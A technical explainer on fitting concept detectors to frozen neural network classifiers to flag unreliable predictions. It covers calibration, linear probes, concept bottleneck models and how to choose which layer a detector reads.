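# Adding Concept Detectors to Trained Neural Networks to Check Whether a Prediction Can Be Relied On

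## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A concept detector is a small model that reads a neural network's internal activations and outputs a score for the presence of one property, such as wheels or stripes, in the network's input. Engineers can add detectors to a trained network without changing it. If the network labels a photograph "truck" but the wheel detector's score is close to zero, the label conflicts with the score, and a program can flag the prediction before anyone acts on it. The idea draws on interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, and on selective prediction, which studies when a model should decline to answer.

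The typical user has a mostly working classifier that they cannot or will not retrain. The training data may be gone, the network may have come from a supplier, or a new version may need to be approved again. This user wants to know whether each prediction can be relied on as it comes in. An overall accuracy of 90% is not enough for this, because it doesn't identify which tenth of the predictions are wrong.

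### Right answers for the wrong reason

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, ran them through the early layers of Google's pretrained Inception network, and fitted a linear classifier to the output. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

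Then 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them right. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, three still did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The eight correct answers are the troubling ones. A wolf on snow gets the correct label, but neither the label nor the accuracy figure shows that the animal had little effect on the prediction.

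The explanations came from LIME, a method that hides patches of an image and records how the class probabilities change. LIME fills a hidden patch with the patch's own average colour, and *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that snow filled in this way still looks like snow, so hiding it may barely change the probabilities. That is a fair objection to the explanation of a single husky picture, but it does not affect the result on the 60 photographs, which is based only on the labels the classifier gave.

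### One small classifier, taken apart

Suppose a network sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into wolves, huskies and trucks. Its input is 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. The network is a chain of layers, each computing a new set of numbers (activations) from the previous set. A late layer has 64 filters, small pattern-matchers that slide across the image, and each filter produces an 8 by 8 grid of responses. The resulting 4,096 numbers are that layer's representation of the photograph.

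The encoder is everything up to the chosen layer, and the head is everything after it. A network can be split at any layer, so it has as many encoders as layers. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the network as f = g ∘ h, where h turns an input x into a representation h(x) and g turns that representation into a prediction. In their notation, a concept is a function c that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A concept detector is a function e that does the same for representations, fitted to make e(h(x)) close to c(x).

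The network is frozen if its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change when a detector is added. The detector takes h(x) as input and sends nothing back to the network, so the class predictions don't change either. Methods that work on an already trained network are called post hoc. The alternative is to build a network around concepts from the start, which requires training a new one.

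The last part of the network, the head, produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. For a photograph with logits of 2 for wolf, 1 for husky and −2 for truck, this gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The largest value, 0.72, is the softmax confidence.

A network's highest softmax probability is the obvious measure to check when deciding whether to trust a prediction, and the network already computes it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as the baseline for detecting errors. They also warned that it is misleading when viewed in isolation, because networks' average confidence in their wrong predictions was high. It can therefore be useful for ranking predictions even though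 it isn't a trustworthy probability of being correct. Any concept check has to show that it adds information beyond this score.

### Three meanings of a robust prediction

Researchers use the word "robust" for at least three assurances, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

The mildest sense of robustness is correctness on ordinary inputs, meaning new inputs from the same source as the training data. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 88.8% of the test images correctly, and those predictions are robust in this sense.

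Robustness can also mean stability under small deliberate changes to the input. An attacker who knows the network can compute a faint pattern that changes the predicted class when added to a photograph, even if the original prediction was correct. Nanda and colleagues made such patterns for images that their network had classified correctly, then asked people whether each picture contained one. People spotted the altered pictures 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

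The remaining sense is validity on shifted data, where inputs come from a new source but nobody is attacking the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on 1,638 web pages split evenly between the same two subjects. The posts contained header lines and author names that revealed the correct label, and the web pages did not. Removing many of those cues from the training data lowered accuracy on the posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%, so choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would have selected the one that did worse on the web pages.

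### Measuring a check

Imagine a check that sorts 1,000 predictions, 900 of them right, into those that pass and those it flags.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 768 | 32 | 800 |
| Flagged | 132 | 68 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of predictions that pass the check, here 80%. Accuracy at that coverage is the share of those predictions that are right, here 768 of 800, or 96%, compared with 90% when there is no check. A false alarm is a flag on a right prediction. The 132 false alarms here are 15% of the right predictions and 66% of all flags. The second figure may matter more to the person who has to review the flags. Papers are not always consistent about which of the two they report.

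Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the classifier and the accept-or-abstain function as a pair. They describe the pair's performance with a risk-coverage curve, which gives the error rate among accepted inputs at each level of coverage. Two checks are only comparable at the same coverage, because a check that accepts only the easiest tenth of the images will have a low error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on the curve. A user can set a tolerable error rate and look for the highest coverage, or set the coverage and look for the lowest error rate. A hospital would probably start from the error rate, while a team with two reviewers and a daily quota would probably start from the coverage.

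The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in a single number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROC values for softmax confidence as a detector of foreign inputs. Three experiments on telling photographs of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 images a network had trained on gave 89.9%, 90.6% and 91.8%. A broader comparison over various datasets gave only 72.6%, so the figure depends heavily on what the foreign inputs look like.

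A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measures the mismatch with the expected calibration error. The paper groups predictions into 15 bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, was overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 16.53%.

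Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. In the example above, T = 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and −2 into 1, 0.5 and −1, and the probabilities become 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The predicted class stays the same because the order does, but the confidence drops. T is set to the value that makes the true labels most probable on labelled examples from outside the training set. This brought the error of the 110-layer network down to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a variant that multiplies the logits by a full table of fitted numbers, overfitted and raised the error to 25.49%.

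Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, still call temperature scaling the most popular method for calibrating classifiers, and trace its formula to a statistical test from 1958. They prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves every predicted class. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that it happens to contain no errors, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero and the classifier's confidence approaches certainty.

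Temperature scaling is the natural alternative to a concept check because it can also be applied to a trained network and takes little compute. However, calibration alone does not separate good predictions from bad ones. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same source. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift. Temperature scaling also uses only the logits. If a wolf and a husky on snow produce the same logits, they receive the same confidence at any temperature, even though their representations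 in earlier layers may differ.

### From explaining networks to checking them

The tools for reading those representations came from research on understanding networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier, called a "probe", to the activations at each of many layers. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the model without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image network trained on 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, while a probe near the output got 31% wrong. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but the later layers put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the network's own classes, but they noted that any other labels could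 be used. A probe trained on a label such as "has wheels" is a concept detector.

A year later, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested, without any fitting, whether single units already act as detectors. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, mostly at the level of pixels. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how far those regions overlapped with each labelled concept. Units for colours and textures dominated the early layers, and more units for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. When they applied a random rotation to that layer's activations, which mixes the units together but keeps all the information, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This shows that single units carry meaning beyond what an arbitrary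 mixture of them would.

Single filters are still poor detectors. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer for each Broden concept and compared it with the best single filter. On average the combinations did better, even for plain colours, where they did up to four times as well. For most categories of concept, accuracy at detecting whether the concept was in the image levelled off by about 50 filters. Anyone who wants a dependable detector has reason to let it use the whole layer.

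*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method that lets users define a concept by example. Someone interested in stripes collects striped pictures and random ones, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The direction that separates them represents "striped". TCAV nudges the activations of zebra pictures in that direction and reports the share of pictures for which the zebra score goes up. The network doesn't need retraining, and some of the experiments used only 30 images per concept. The result describes zebras as a class ("stripes matter"), and a person has to read and judge it. It doesn't show whether the network's prediction for a particular new photograph can be relied on.

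In 2020, Nanda and colleagues set out to remove that human step. They argued that wolf-and-snow reasoning could not scale as long as people had to label the concepts and decide whether each one suited the prediction. Their method derives its concepts from the class labels and uses a program to check whether they suit each prediction.

### The four parts of a check

Later versions differ in almost every detail, but each needs the same four parts. The first is a representation, which consists of a chosen layer's activations for the input. The second is a detector for each concept, which turns those activations into a score. The third is a rule that links concepts to predictions, for instance that trucks have wheels and wolves do not. The fourth is a threshold for how much disagreement with the rule is too much, together with an action to take when a prediction crosses it. The actions that Guo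 and colleagues describe for low confidence also apply here. For example, a self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors for braking, and a diagnosis system can hand the patient to a doctor.

Suppose the small network labels a photograph "truck", the wheel detector outputs 0.08, and the rule requires at least 0.5. The check flags the prediction, and a person looks at the picture. If it shows a husky, the check has caught an error. But the low output may have another cause. The layer may have discarded the information that distinguishes wheels from other round things, or the detector may have learned to respond to roads because all its training pictures of wheels had roads in them. A truck seen from straight ahead may also show no wheels. In that case the network and the detector are both right, and the rule has caused a false alarm.

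## How a concept detector is fitted to a frozen network

Building the wheel detector in the truck example requires some labelled photographs and one pass of each through the frozen network. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), a paper on attacking rules such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign", attaches a linear classifier to a hidden layer for each concept and trains it while the network's weights stay fixed. Adding concepts after training makes sense when nobody knew beforehand which ones would matter, for instance because the network is now used on a new kind of data.

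### Collecting examples and storing activations

The first step is to choose a layer. This choice limits what the detector can pick up, and the next section covers it. The example here uses the late layer of the small network described earlier, whose 64 filters each produce an 8 by 8 grid of responses.

Someone then collects photographs with and without wheels, which don't have to come from the network's training data. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used 50 pairs of images per concept, and in all but one of its experiments the images came from a separate dataset.

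A detector fitted on borrowed images may be less accurate on the network's own kind of image. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the detector's expected error there. That error is at most the error on the borrowed images, plus half a measure of how different the two collections are, plus two terms that the researchers treat as constant or negligible if the concept means the same thing in both. They estimate the difference by training a classifier to tell borrowed images from the network's own. If even a simple classifier can do this, the detector's error could be much larger on the network's own images than on the borrowed ones. The test needs no concept labels, so an engineer can run it before paying for any.

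A program runs each photograph through the frozen network once, up to the chosen layer, and saves the activations with the photograph's label. Engineers can then fit many detectors to the saved activations without running the network again. At four bytes per number, the 4,096 activations for one photograph take up 16 kilobytes, so ten thousand photographs need about 160 megabytes.

In larger networks, a layer's grids can contain millions of numbers. *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020), which deals mainly with medical images, therefore pools each filter's grid into a single number before fitting, and reports that this improved the fit. In the small network, pooling would reduce 4,096 numbers to 64.

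### Fitting the logistic detector

The standard detector is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w · z + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the representation, w holds one weight for each activation in z, and b is a constant called the bias. The product w · z is the sum of each activation times its weight. The sigmoid converts w · z + b to a number between 0 and 1. Nanda and colleagues use a separate sigmoid for each concept instead of one softmax over all of them, because several concepts can be present in the same picture.

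Suppose the representation has only three numbers, z = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the detector has w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The products are 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 1.1. Adding the bias gives a score of 0.6, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of about 0.65.

Fitting means finding the w and b that minimize the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the stored examples:

L = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

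The label c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. With p = 0.65, the loss is 0.44 if the photograph shows wheels and 1.04 if it doesn't. The gradient, which the fitting program uses to adjust the parameters, is (p − c)z for the weights and p − c for the bias. If wheels are present, one step of size 0.1 moves w to (0.87, 0.26, −0.38) and b to −0.46, and the probability for this photograph rises to 0.69. The program repeats these steps over all the examples until the loss stops falling. Because the representations stay fixed, the loss has no local minima for the program to get stuck in, unlike the loss for training a whole network.

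The detector divides the space of representations in two. The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the score w · z + b is positive, and the points where the score is zero form a flat surface called a hyperplane. Everything on the positive side, a half-space, counts as "wheels". Any other threshold also gives a half-space, as Dankworth and Schwalbe note. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 requires a score above 0.85 instead of 0, which shifts the boundary parallel to itself. The example above, with its score of 0.6, then falls on the "no wheels" side.

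ResNet18, a common small image network, has a 512-number representation, and a detector on that representation has 513 parameters. Detectors for the 45 concepts that Nanda and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 would need 45 × 513 = 23,085 parameters, compared with roughly 11 million in the network itself.

Even so, 513 parameters are more than enough to fit 100 examples. In a 512-dimensional space, a hyperplane can split 100 points in any way, unless the points fall in some special arrangement. A detector fitted to 50 pairs of images could therefore classify them all correctly even with shuffled labels, so its accuracy on those images is no evidence that it works. Plain logistic regression also never converges in this case, because larger weights always lower the loss a little further, and the probabilities drift towards 0 and 1.

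The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the size of the weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, which fits the hyperplane with the widest gap between the positive and negative examples. It outputs a signed score, which takes a further step to convert into a probability. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists a method that needs no optimization, in which the average representation of the negative examples is subtracted from that of the positive ones and the result is scaled to length one.

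### Setting the threshold and attaching the output

Nanda and colleagues count a concept as detected if its probability is above 0.5. This is a reasonable default, but another threshold may work better, depending on the rule that will use the detector. Choosing that threshold requires examples that were not used to fit the detector.

Suppose 100 such photographs show wheels and 400 do not. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds wheels in 90 of the 100 and wrongly reports them in 20 of the 400. With a threshold of 0.3, the counts are 97 and 60. If the rule is that trucks must have wheels, the lower threshold cuts false alarms on real trucks from 10% to 3%, but it lets through 15% of the wheel-less pictures that the network labels "truck", up from 5%. The 15% and 5% are probably too low, because a picture that the network mistakes for a truck is likely to have a truck-like representation,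 and the detector works from the same representation. The detector's probabilities may also be overconfident after fitting on so few examples. Laplace calibration, discussed below with object detectors, is one way to correct this.

The last step is to attach the detector as an extra output, so that the program returns a concept score along with the class probabilities. The class prediction is still g(h(x)), with the same h and g, so it can't change.

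That argument assumes that fitting the detector does not change the network, but two mistakes can easily change it. An engineer may forget to exclude the network's weights from the fitting step, or may leave batch normalization layers in training mode. These layers rescale activations using running averages, which keep updating in training mode even if every weight is fixed, so the predictions drift. Comparing the network's class scores on the same few hundred images before and after fitting will reveal either mistake.

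### Detectors of other shapes

A single linear score does not suit every concept. Kůr and colleagues split a detector into two functions, e = σ ∘ π. The probe π extracts what the representation contains about the concept, which can be a number or a map. The activation function σ (here not necessarily a sigmoid) turns that into a score between 0 and 1. Kůr and colleagues place single neurons, TCAV's linear classifier and nonlinear regions in this framework, and regression vectors and 1×1 convolutions also fit.

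| Detector | Probe π | Activation σ | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Picks one activation | Rescaling or a cut-off | One unit already tracks the concept |
| Linear direction | w · z + b | Sigmoid, or a step at zero | The concept is either present or absent |
| Regression vector | v · z | Rescaling to the range 0 to 1 | The concept comes in degrees |
| 1×1 convolution | w · z + b at each location | Maximum or average, then sigmoid | The location matters |
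| Nonlinear region | Kernel support vector classifier | Step at zero | Examples form several separate clusters |

A single neuron needs no fitted weights, only a cut-off, but the evidence from Fong and Vedaldi described above favours using the whole layer.

Regression vectors represent concepts that are measured quantities. Graziani and colleagues studied a breast cancer classifier to find out whether its activations encoded the area of the cell nuclei, which pathologists consider when they grade a tumour. With a yes-or-no detector, they would have had to choose a cutoff for "large" in advance. Instead, they measured the area in pixels on a small set of images (they suggest around 30 or more) and used least squares to find the vector v for which v · z came closest to the measured values. With so few images and so many activations, ordinary least squares overfits for the reason given above,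 so they also tested ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of v.

A 1×1 convolution applies the same linear detector at every position in a layer's grid. In the small network, the detector would have 64 weights and a bias, and would output an 8 by 8 map of wheel scores. A linear detector on all 4,096 activations would have 4,097 parameters and would have to learn separately what a wheel looks like at the bottom left and at the bottom right. The map can also support rules about position, such as that wheels should be below the cab.

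Averaging the map's pre-sigmoid scores gives the same result as averaging each filter's grid and then applying the detector once, because both steps are linear. An engineer who has already fitted a detector to averaged activations can therefore apply its weights at each location to get a rough map without further training. But averaging dilutes small features, so a wheel that covers two of the 64 positions gets only 1/32 of the weight. Taking the maximum keeps the wheel's full score but may react to one stray position.

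Nonlinear regions handle concepts that no flat boundary can separate. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of stripes in a network that sorts tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Because the network's last step is linear, training pushes the network to arrange the four classes so that flat boundaries separate them. Training doesn't push it to do the same for stripes, because it never had labels for them. The classes might, for example, form four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line could then separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line could separate the two striped classes from the two plain ones.

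Crabbé and van der Schaar detect a concept by how close a representation is to known examples. They measure closeness with a kernel, a function that gives a high value for two representations that are close together and a low value for two that are far apart. For a new representation, they average its kernel values with the positive examples (striped pictures, say) and subtract the average for the negative examples. A result above zero means the surroundings are mostly striped. Doing this directly would require comparing every new picture with every stored example, so they fit a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples. They report that the resulting regions describe how concepts are spread through the representation substantially more accurately than linear boundaries do.

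The problem is less common than the square example suggests. With 512 dimensions, a hyperplane can split four tight clusters into any two groups, unless their centres lie close to a single plane. But real concepts can have many more clusters, which makes a flat boundary more likely to fail. A flexible detector is also better able to compute a concept that the network itself does not use, a problem discussed later.

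Kůr and colleagues also prove bounds on how well a set of concepts can reproduce a network's outputs, but the bounds require a decoder that rebuilds the representation from the concepts. Separately fitted detectors have no decoder, so these bounds don't directly apply. Forty-five good detectors could still miss whatever drove a particular prediction.

### Training concepts and classes together

Detectors fitted post hoc leave the network as it was. Other ways of adding concepts change more of it.

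| Method | What the fitting changes | Effect on the class prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc detectors | Only the detectors | None |
| Joint training | Every weight in the network | Comes from a different network |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | Adds concept vectors and replaces the head | Depends only on the concept scores |
| Bottleneck with a residual | The same, plus a second head on the full representation | Depends on the concept scores and a correction |
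| Editing the activations | Adds a probe and, optionally, retrains the head | Can change when a person corrects a concept |

Nanda and colleagues describe joint training as an alternative to their post-hoc method. It starts from an untrained network with class and concept outputs and minimizes λL_class + (1 − λ)L_concept, where L_class is the usual loss for the class labels and L_concept is the sum of the binary cross-entropies for all the concepts. Both losses train the shared layers, so the representation also adapts to the concepts. They suggest choosing λ, between 0 and 1, by cross-validation.

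The two losses start on very different scales. Before training, each of the 45 detectors outputs about 0.5 and has a loss of about 0.69, so L_concept starts near 31. With ten classes, L_class starts near 2.3. Weighting the losses equally, with a λ of 0.5, would make the concept term more than 13 times as large as the class term at the start. The two terms are initially equal only when λ is about 0.93.

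Training a network with concepts can make them easier to recover. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared linear probes, fitted to ordinary networks after training, with networks trained to predict through a layer of named concepts. In one comparison, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the networks trained with concepts. The paper concludes that anyone who knows in advance which concepts practitioners will use should train with them.

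That advice doesn't help someone who cannot retrain, and the loss may be smaller for some kinds of concept. Nanda and colleagues say that joint training led to "similar statistics" in their experiments, although they left a detailed comparison for later. Their concepts come from the class labels, which the network has already learned to separate, so it isn't surprising that post-hoc detectors found them. Nanda and colleagues also trained all their networks from scratch for the study, so the experiments don't directly test the case that motivates the method, adding detectors to a network that another team trained.

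### Routing the prediction through the concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the frozen encoder but discards the head. Yuksekgonul and colleagues build one by fitting a vector for each concept and measuring how far the representation extends along each vector. They then train a new linear layer to predict the class from these concept scores alone. A penalty keeps most of the layer's weights at or near zero, so a person can see which concepts support each class. In their CIFAR models, for example, "rose" depends on flower, thorns and red.

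The bottleneck bases its predictions on readable concepts, but those predictions can differ from the original model's. Accuracy fell from 88.8% for the original model to 77.7% for the bottleneck on CIFAR-10, and from 70.1% to 52.0% on CIFAR-100. A skin-lesion classifier with only eight concepts came much closer to the original, with an AUROC of 0.947 compared with 0.963. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the bottleneck's performance as comparable on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is generous to the CIFAR-10 result, where the 11-point drop means that at least 11% of the test images got a different label. A user who needs approval for each new version of a model would have to seek it again for the bottleneck.

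To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual, a second linear layer that takes the full representation and corrects the bottleneck's output. This raises accuracy to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100. The residual recovers 16 of the 18 points lost on CIFAR-100, which means much of that model's accuracy comes from information outside the named concepts. They found that the residual mostly changes the prediction when the bottleneck is wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. A more recent variant, *Concepts from Representations* (2026), rebuilds the image's representation as a combination of a few concepts and trains a linear layer on the rebuilt version.

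Good accuracy doesn't show that a bottleneck's concepts mean anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones and found that the models could still reach competitive accuracy. They illustrate how this can happen with representations that have 512 numbers each but vary along only 50 independent directions. Fifty random projections will almost certainly preserve all the information, so a new linear layer can undo the projections and apply the original classifier, whatever the 50 scores are named.

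A bottleneck is also awkward for this kind of check. The truck check needs the program to compute the class and the wheel score separately, but a bottleneck without a residual calculates the class from the wheel score and the other concept scores. If the detector misses the wheels, the "truck" score may fall too, which would remove the disagreement that the check is meant to flag.

Detectors can also be used to change a prediction without replacing the head. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024) fit a linear or nonlinear probe to a trained network, using a validation set with concept labels. A doctor who disagrees with a chest X-ray classifier can then enter the correct findings. The program searches for a representation close to the original for which the probe's output matches those findings, and passes it to the head, which may give a different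 diagnosis. No weights change during this correction. Marcinkevičs and colleagues also fine-tune the network to respond better to such corrections, and the version they implement updates the head but not the encoder or the probe.

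## Which layer the detector reads and which errors that leaves visible

The wheel detector described above reads a late layer of the small network, but the same fitting program could attach it to any other layer. The choice of layer affects both how accurately the detector finds wheels and which of the network's mistakes it can catch. The layer that is best for accuracy is often a poor one for catching mistakes.

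### What each layer holds

In a convolutional network, such as the small example network, a filter in the first layers covers only a small patch of the picture, so it can respond to an edge or a colour but not to a whole truck. Later filters combine the responses of earlier ones and cover more of the picture, so the network has to detect simple properties before whole objects. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on, so they could in principle recognize large objects in their early layers.

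In practice they build up in the same order. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found this in four vision transformers by labelling each neuron with whichever of 20,000 common English words best fit the images that activated it most. Colours were the main category in the first layer, where one transformer had 19 neurons labelled "green", but were almost absent from the last. Textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed much the same progression.

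Training does little to preserve colour in late layers. The loss depends only on the class, and trucks come in every colour, so keeping the paint colour doesn't help a network separate trucks from huskies. The same is true of shapes that don't help separate the classes. Each layer can lose information, for instance by setting negative values to zero or averaging over positions, and later layers cannot recover it. Dorszewski and colleagues found that after three of the transformers were trained further on eight types of blood cell, the late layers held fewer distinct concepts, with a larger share of neurons for colours and textures and a smaller share for objects and activities. A layer that suits a wheel detector may therefore no longer suit it after the network is fine-tuned for another task.

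However, neuron labels can exaggerate the loss of simple concepts in later layers. Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to whole layers and found that accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose in the higher layers. Colour may have no neuron of its own in the last layer but still be spread across many neurons, where a linear detector can pick it up. Dorszewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple concepts stayed available through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

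A detector can fail even when the layer still contains the concept. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which fits similar detectors to a chess-playing network, points out that an encrypted image contains the same information as the original. A late layer may hold the colour of the truck in a form that a nonlinear detector can read but a linear one can't.

### Grids, pooled vectors and tokens

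An engineer also has to decide whether the detector reads a convolutional layer's full grid or a pooled version of it. Pooling makes the detector smaller but discards the location of each response. In many networks, including ResNet18, the head receives only the pooled vector, so the grid just before pooling contains information that the head never gets.

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. In the transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, each token has 768 numbers. Many classifiers add a summary token that gathers information from all the patches, and the head reads only that token's final vector.

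A detector on the summary token suits yes-or-no concepts. Applying one detector to every patch token gives a 14 by 14 map, much like a 1×1 convolution, but the map needs checking against a few labelled pictures. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) cites work that added "register" tokens to large vision transformers to remove abnormal attention patterns, in which the exchange of information between patches stops making visual sense. With language models, one must also choose which word's token to read, as discussed later.

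### The best layer depends on the concept

*Concept Probing* (Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) reports that a detector's performance depends heavily on the layer it reads. The paper proposes choosing the layer automatically for each concept, based on how informative and how regular the layer's representations are with respect to that concept.

Two concepts in the same network can be easiest to detect at different layers. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted linear detectors at several depths. One concept was "snake", which covers 17 of the classes. Its detectors found no sign of the concept in the earliest layer and became steadily more accurate with depth. The other concept was a boundary between fine detail and a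 smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds against a flat background. Its detectors were most accurate in the middle of the network.

Konz and colleagues suggest that this is because the snake concept comes from the class labels. The network has to separate snakes from everything else at its output, whereas the boundary is a feature that later layers combine into objects. By this reasoning, detectors for concepts derived from class labels belong near the end of the network, and texture detectors belong earlier. Detectors for parts of objects, such as wheels, probably belong somewhere in between.

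Konz and colleagues also tested whether a few training images were responsible for each concept. They ranked the training images with TRAK, a method that estimates how much each one influenced the detector's output. They removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, retrained the networks and fitted new detectors. Accuracy did not change for either concept, even when they removed 10,000 images, about 8% of the training set. The set contained only about 2,190 snake photographs, so at least 7,800 of the 10,000 removed images showed no snake.

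After removing the images, Konz and colleagues fitted detectors at only one layer, the third of the network's four main stages. The concepts were still readable there, but the best layer could have changed without their noticing, so the experiment does not fully support the paper's conclusion that a concept's location in the network stays the same. The boundary detectors also had only 20 validation images, so each image accounted for five percentage points. Still, the result gives some hope that a chosen layer will remain usable if a supplier retrains the network on slightly different data. The detector would need refitting, because retraining changes what each activation represents.

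Two studies of language models describe other ways that high accuracy at a layer can mislead. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the most accurate layer may simply be the one where the positive and negative examples differ most in surface form. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that residual connections carry information forward, so a concept can be readable many layers after the network computed it. The paper therefore selects the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply. The warning about surface form matters more for a prediction check, because a wheel detector may look most accurate at a layer that responds to the asphalt under the wheels. It hardly matters for the check which layer first computed that wheels were present.

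A sensible procedure is to fit the same detector at five or six layers and compare the results on held-out images like those the network will receive. For composite shapes and body parts, the search can skip the shallow layers, as *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) does, because those layers mostly capture colour and texture. The layer with the highest score then needs a test on new images, since the best of six scores is partly luck. Some of these images should be ones that the network misclassifies, because a detector that is accurate only when the network is right can't reveal the network's errors.

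### Combining several layers

A concept detector can read several layers at once. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023), short for "guided concept projection vectors", combines layers of object detectors, which are networks that find and label the objects in a scene. For each training image, the method needs a mask that marks the pixels showing the concept. A program then finds one weight for each filter in a layer so that the weighted sum of the layer's grids, enlarged to image size, matches the mask as closely as possible.

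The resulting vector of weights describes how one layer represents one object. To cover several layers, the program repeats the process at each layer and joins the vectors end to end. It then clusters the vectors from many images, and the average of each cluster represents a concept or a variant of one. In one layer, for example, the vectors for cars split into clusters for near, middle and distant cars.

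Mikriukov and colleagues tested the vectors on six vehicle and animal concepts in YOLOv5, an object detector. They computed a vector for each new mask and assigned it to the cluster with the nearest average. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false ones, was 0.891 with one layer and 0.907 with two or three. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.03. With stricter clustering, using three layers cut the average number of clusters from 20.4 to 16.9, closer to the ideal of one per concept.

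This test also requires a mask for every new picture, which a program checking live predictions would not have. Averaged vectors can produce a map for a new picture that has no mask. For a live check, it is simpler to join the activations of two layers and fit one linear detector to the combined vector.

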